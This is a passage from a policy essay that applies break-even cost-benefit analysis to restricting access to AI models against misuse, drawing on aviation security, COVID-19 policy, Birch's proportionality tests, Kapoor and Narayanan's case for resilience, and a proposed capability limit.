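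The share of harm that a control removes depends on what other developers do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that money allocated using such formulas may not go where it would reduce the risk of terrorism most. Multiplying a fixed threat by a fixed vulnerability leaves out how the attacker responds to the defence.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, reply that many terrorists adapt badly. They cite interviews and court records from Spain and the UK that describe militants as unskilled, error-prone and poor at planning. Their next target looks nearly random to anyone trying to predict it. This reply is fair for attackers of that time, but a capable AI model could supply some of the planning they lacked. Switching to another chatbot also takes far less skill than finding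 a new way onto an aircraft.

AI misuse also differs from a virus in that a few attacks, or one, might account for nearly all the harm. Tens of millions of Americans caught COVID-19 in 2020, so the average cost of an infection was a good guide to the total. Righetti's middle estimate for the scenario with AI is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. An expected-cost calculation needs the mean, which is well above the middle estimate in such a lopsided range. If the range is roughly lognormal, a common shape for a product of uncertain factors, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year, and the worst 5% of possibilities contribute about half of it.

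An expected toll of that kind is an average, and in most years nobody dies. A government that paid for a restriction would see no benefit from it in those years.

### How likely an attack has to be

Stewart and Mueller could not estimate the probability of another hijacking like those of 11 September 2001, so they calculated how likely such an attack would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself. A measure's net benefit is the probability of an attack that would otherwise succeed, times the loss it would cause, times the share of the risk the measure removes, minus the measure's cost.

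Stewart and Mueller found that a second barrier in front of the cockpit door, costing $13.5 million a year for all US airliners, was worth having if such an attack would otherwise happen once in 200 years. Air marshals, costing $1.2 billion a year, were worth having only if more than two such attacks would otherwise happen every year. Stewart and Mueller assessed both measures as additions to existing security layers, which left less for the marshals to prevent. They assumed that the layers fail independently but acknowledged that they may not.

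The same method works for AI. Let $p$ be the annual probability, with no controls, of a catastrophic attack that AI makes possible, and $H$ the loss if it happens. Safeguards remove a share $s$ of the expected harm and cost $C_s$. A restriction removes a share $r$ and costs $C_r$. The total costs of the two policies are

$$C_s + (1-s)\,pH \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_r + (1-r)\,pH$$

so the restriction is the better policy when

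$$(r-s)\,pH > C_r - C_s$$

and the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C_r - C_s}{(r-s)\,H}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people. At $11 million per death, the loss is $11 trillion. Safeguards remove 70% of the expected harm, while a restriction removes 90% but costs $50 billion a year more, or about $150 per American. The extra 20% is worth $2.2 trillion per attack, so the restriction breaks even if the probability of an attack is about 2.3% a year, or one attack every 44 years. The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time.

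| Invented case | Extra share of harm removed | Loss from an attack | Extra cost per year | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | $11 trillion | $50 billion | 2.3% |
| Ten times as many deaths | 20% | $110 trillion | $50 billion | 0.23% |
| Substitution lowers $r$ to 0.75 | 5% | $11 trillion | $50 billion | 9.1% |
| The model would have saved 10,000 lives a year | 20% | $11 trillion | $160 billion | 7.3% |

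The result is very sensitive to $r - s$, a small difference between two poorly known numbers. If each share could be 10 points higher or lower, the difference could be anywhere from zero to 40 points. The break-even probability would be 1.1% if the difference were 40 points, but if it were zero, no probability would be high enough to justify the restriction.

Better estimates of $r$ and $s$ would not settle the matter either. Righetti's middle estimates imply that AI adds 12,000 deaths a year. Preventing another 20% of them would be worth about $26 billion, so a restriction that costs $50 billion would not be worthwhile. The means of the same ranges, again assuming a lognormal shape, imply about 50,000 added deaths a year. Preventing 20% of those would be worth about $110 billion, more than twice the restriction's cost. The mean is the right figure for expected cost, but it depends heavily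 on the upper end of the range, about which Righetti could know least.

The case for a restriction is much weaker for common cybercrime. A restriction that costs $50 billion and prevents another 20% of the harm breaks even only if AI is causing $250 billion of damage a year. That is half of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use for the world's total damage from cyberattacks, with or without AI. Preventing rare disasters would have to be the main justification for a restriction this expensive.

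### A restriction added to safeguards

So far, the calculation has treated safeguards and restrictions as rivals, but a developer can use both. If the restriction removes a share $a$ of the harm that the safeguards miss, then together they remove

$$r = 1 - (1-s)(1-a)$$

In the starting case, $a$ is two-thirds. Holding it there while the safeguards get better or worse gives these results:

| Share of harm that safeguards remove | Break-even probability for adding the restriction |
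|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 6.8% |

Better safeguards make it harder to justify restricting access to a model, just as kitchen inspections made it harder to justify closing the street stalls. The case for withholding a model is strongest when the developer's safeguards are weak, but the developer can improve them.

The table assumes that the restriction always stops two-thirds of what remains, though the true share could be higher or lower. If several safeguards share a weakness, vetting might stop most of the people who exploit it. But those who get past good safeguards may also be the most able to steal a vetted user's account.

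The severity of the threat can determine whether an AI restriction is worth its cost, as it can for school closures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median answers imply that AI still adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic after closed weights, jailbreak protection and DNA screening. If each epidemic killed a million people, preventing all the remaining harm would be worth $11 billion a year, so a $50 billion restriction could not pay for itself even if it worked perfectly. If each killed ten million, preventing that harm would be worth $110 billion, and the restriction would pay for itself if it prevented about half of it.

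Before adopting a broad restriction, a planner should also try cheaper ways to reduce the remaining harm, such as stricter DNA screening or funding for software repairs.

### How much to spend and what to buy

The economist Charles Jones draws a different lesson from the same pandemic. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that the US effectively spent about 4% of GDP, in lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think that the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so comparable spending might be worthwhile. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. (Jones is concerned with human extinction, including from AI that nobody controls, so misuse is only part of his subject.)

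In his model, the best share of income to spend, $x$, satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk itself, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With what Jones considers cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP. His full model gives 15.8% at its baseline settings, and an average of 8.1% across ten million simulations with varied inputs. None of these results places any value on future generations.

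The effectiveness of the spending is an assumption. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate, and his simulations vary that share from 0% to 99%. The best amount to spend is zero if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline, and it is also zero in a third of his simulations.

Willingness to pay is the most that a complete solution would be worth, and it doesn't show how partial solutions rank. In the starting case above, an attack probability of 2.3% makes the expected harm about $250 billion a year, which is the ceiling. A restriction that costs $50 billion more than safeguards is well below that, but it only breaks even at this probability, and it would be a waste if other models replaced most of the lost access. If policies only had to cost less than the ceiling, nearly all of them would pass, just as nearly every pandemic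 measure would if it were compared only with having no measures.

The 4% of GDP is not evidence of good spending either, and Jones writes that there is "little sense" that it was optimal. It also leaves out the learning loss from school closures, which Irons and Raftery put at $2 trillion, more than twice the 4% itself. By their estimate, better policies would have cut the total cost of the pandemic by more than half. Americans may have been right to spend heavily against COVID-19 but wrong about some of the measures they chose.

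Under Jones's argument, a cost of tens of billions of dollars is not enough reason to reject an AI restriction, since 4% of US GDP is more than $1 trillion. But the argument equally supports a large budget for safeguards and repairs, and Jones does not say which policies governments should adopt.

### Whether to minimise expected cost

An expected-cost rule treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that this assumes an attitude to risk that many reasonable people don't share. *Preparing for the next pandemic* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed four years of healthy life to an even chance of ten years or none. The gamble has the higher average, but Birch sees nothing irrational in refusing it.

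An analyst can allow for such caution by giving catastrophic losses extra weight. If each of the million deaths in the starting case counts five times, the break-even probability falls from 2.3% to 0.45%. But Birch thinks a democracy should not leave the choice of weight to experts. He also doubts that probabilities with very wide ranges can guide a decision, or that children's lost education and other people's lives can be compared on a common scale.

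Stewart and Mueller argue that governments should be risk-neutral because they can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. This argument is convincing for a hijacked aircraft, but much less so for an attack that kills tens of millions of people, because no larger institution could absorb the loss.

Birch proposes that governments take proportionate precautions against urgent and credible threats of grave harm, instead of calculating a single total. To be proportionate, a precaution must pass four tests. It must be permissible in principle. It must be adequate, meaning that it lowers the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, as far as any permissible option can. It must cause no harm beyond what adequacy reasonably requires. It must also be consistent, meaning that it does not create a new threat as serious as the one it addresses. An assembly of 150 to 300 randomly chosen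 citizens would make the value judgements, and experts would supply the facts. The experts could include cost-benefit results in their evidence, but those results would not determine the decision.

These tests can lead to a different decision than minimising expected cost. In March 2020, the UK government's advisers estimated that closing schools would cut the reproduction number by 10–20%, but could not tell whether this would bring it below 1. Birch finds it plausible that a citizens' assembly would have accepted one long closure that year and another in early 2021, but not indefinitely repeated closures. Irons and Raftery's optimal policy for the US in 2020 included no school closures beyond the normal holidays. An assembly whose priority was to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed could reasonably reject a calculation that averages that outcome with milder ones.

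For AI, the case for a restriction would depend largely on the test of adequacy. A restriction is excessive if safeguards that remove 70% of the harm leave a risk that citizens accept. Otherwise, it may be necessary even though it costs more than the expected harm it prevents. The consistency test would count against a restriction that also stopped people from using the model to repair software.

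Courts use a similar test, but they treat a measure as necessary unless a less restrictive alternative would be equally effective (Möller 2021, *The Proportionality of Lockdowns*). Lockdowns passed this stage fairly easily, partly because such extreme measures tend to work. A restriction that removes 90% of the harm would also pass, because safeguards that remove 70% are not equally effective. A court would then have to weigh the severity of the restriction against its benefit. Möller argues that governments never properly and publicly assessed the burdens lockdowns placed on people, and that courts should examine each measure in a package separately.

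Both procedures need estimates. An assembly cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size, and the plain language that Birch recommends could hide important differences. UK officials, for example, use "remote chance" for any probability up to about 5%, a label that Birch thinks is too reassuring. The break-even probabilities of 0.23% and 2.3% would both be called remote chances, so an assembly deciding on an AI restriction would need the numbers as well.

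### The case for less restrictive means

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should meet AI risks mainly by making society more resilient. They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to act on anticipated harm, burden people who are not responsible for it, and bypass the normal process of government. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had all three features.

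Their main practical objection is that restrictions on AI will not stay effective. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, but they could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind frontier models. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and eventually require licences for research. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

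Kapoor and Narayanan point to software security as an alternative. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems, and the tools became a normal part of defence. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

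In the break-even rule, resilience lowers either the loss from an attack or its chance of success. It does this whichever model the attacker uses, so switching models doesn't reduce its benefit. If better preparation halved the loss in the starting case, the break-even probability for the restriction would double to 4.5%.

But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers once brought down major websites, and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They also admit the US government has done little to build resilience. A fair comparison would weigh an actual restriction against the preparation a government is likely to pay for. Weighing it against an ideal programme repeats the comparison between the optimal pandemic policy and what the states managed at the time. Resilience also takes years to build, while a developer can withhold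 a model the same day.

Restrictions sometimes work. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Vermeer concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easily accessible would need rules closer to those for genetic engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is therefore strongest for capabilities that others can copy cheaply, and weaker for those that still require a huge number of specialised chips.

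### A limit above which no access is safe

All of these approaches assume that some form of access is acceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which reserves frontier systems for vetted organisations, also includes a capability boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

One argument for such a limit is that malicious people can gain access through vetted organisations. Suppose 100 organisations can use a dangerous model without its safeguards, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting a malicious insider or thief gain access to it. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. That may be tolerable for some capabilities, since most thieves would not attempt an attack and most attempts would fail, but it may not be for a capability that could kill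 a large share of humanity. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw them.

Safeguards face a similar problem of scale. If a system created a 1% annual chance of an attack that killed a billion people, safeguards that removed 99.9% of the risk would still leave an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, and no feasible test could confirm that they worked that well. A society can learn from fraud, and even from a pandemic, but it may not get another chance after a large enough catastrophe. That is a reason to refuse the gamble even when its expected value looks favourable.

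A limit of this kind partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for a stated stopping point, because every system below it would face only ordinary safeguards and tiered access. It would also suit Birch's procedure, because a citizens' assembly could debate the limit in advance, without the pressure of an emergency, and decide how much risk the public will accept.

Their objections still apply to enforcement. If one country observes the limit and another doesn't, the second will still build the dangerous system, and the first may have no equally capable system to defend itself with. Under Birch's test of consistency, a government would have to take that risk seriously before imposing the limit alone.

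The limit could also lead to deaths. Jones reports from his earlier work that if AI lowers ordinary mortality, for instance by curing diseases, people who care only about their own survival and income may rationally accept fairly large risks in return. Birch points out that forgoing medical breakthroughs doesn't violate anyone's right to life. That makes the limit permissible in principle, but patients who would have been cured would still go without a cure. The more a system could do for medicine, the stronger the evidence of danger should be before a government forbids it.

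Deciding where to set the capability limit is harder still. MAIAM describes three ways to judge a system's capability. Developers know beforehand how much computing power training will use, but its relation to capability changes as methods improve. Benchmark scores can mislead if the questions leaked into the training data. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are the best guide, but they require a system that already exists. A limit on building a system must therefore rely on a forecast of its capabilities. Limiting deployment instead allows the finished system to be tested first, but by then its weights exist and could be stolen.
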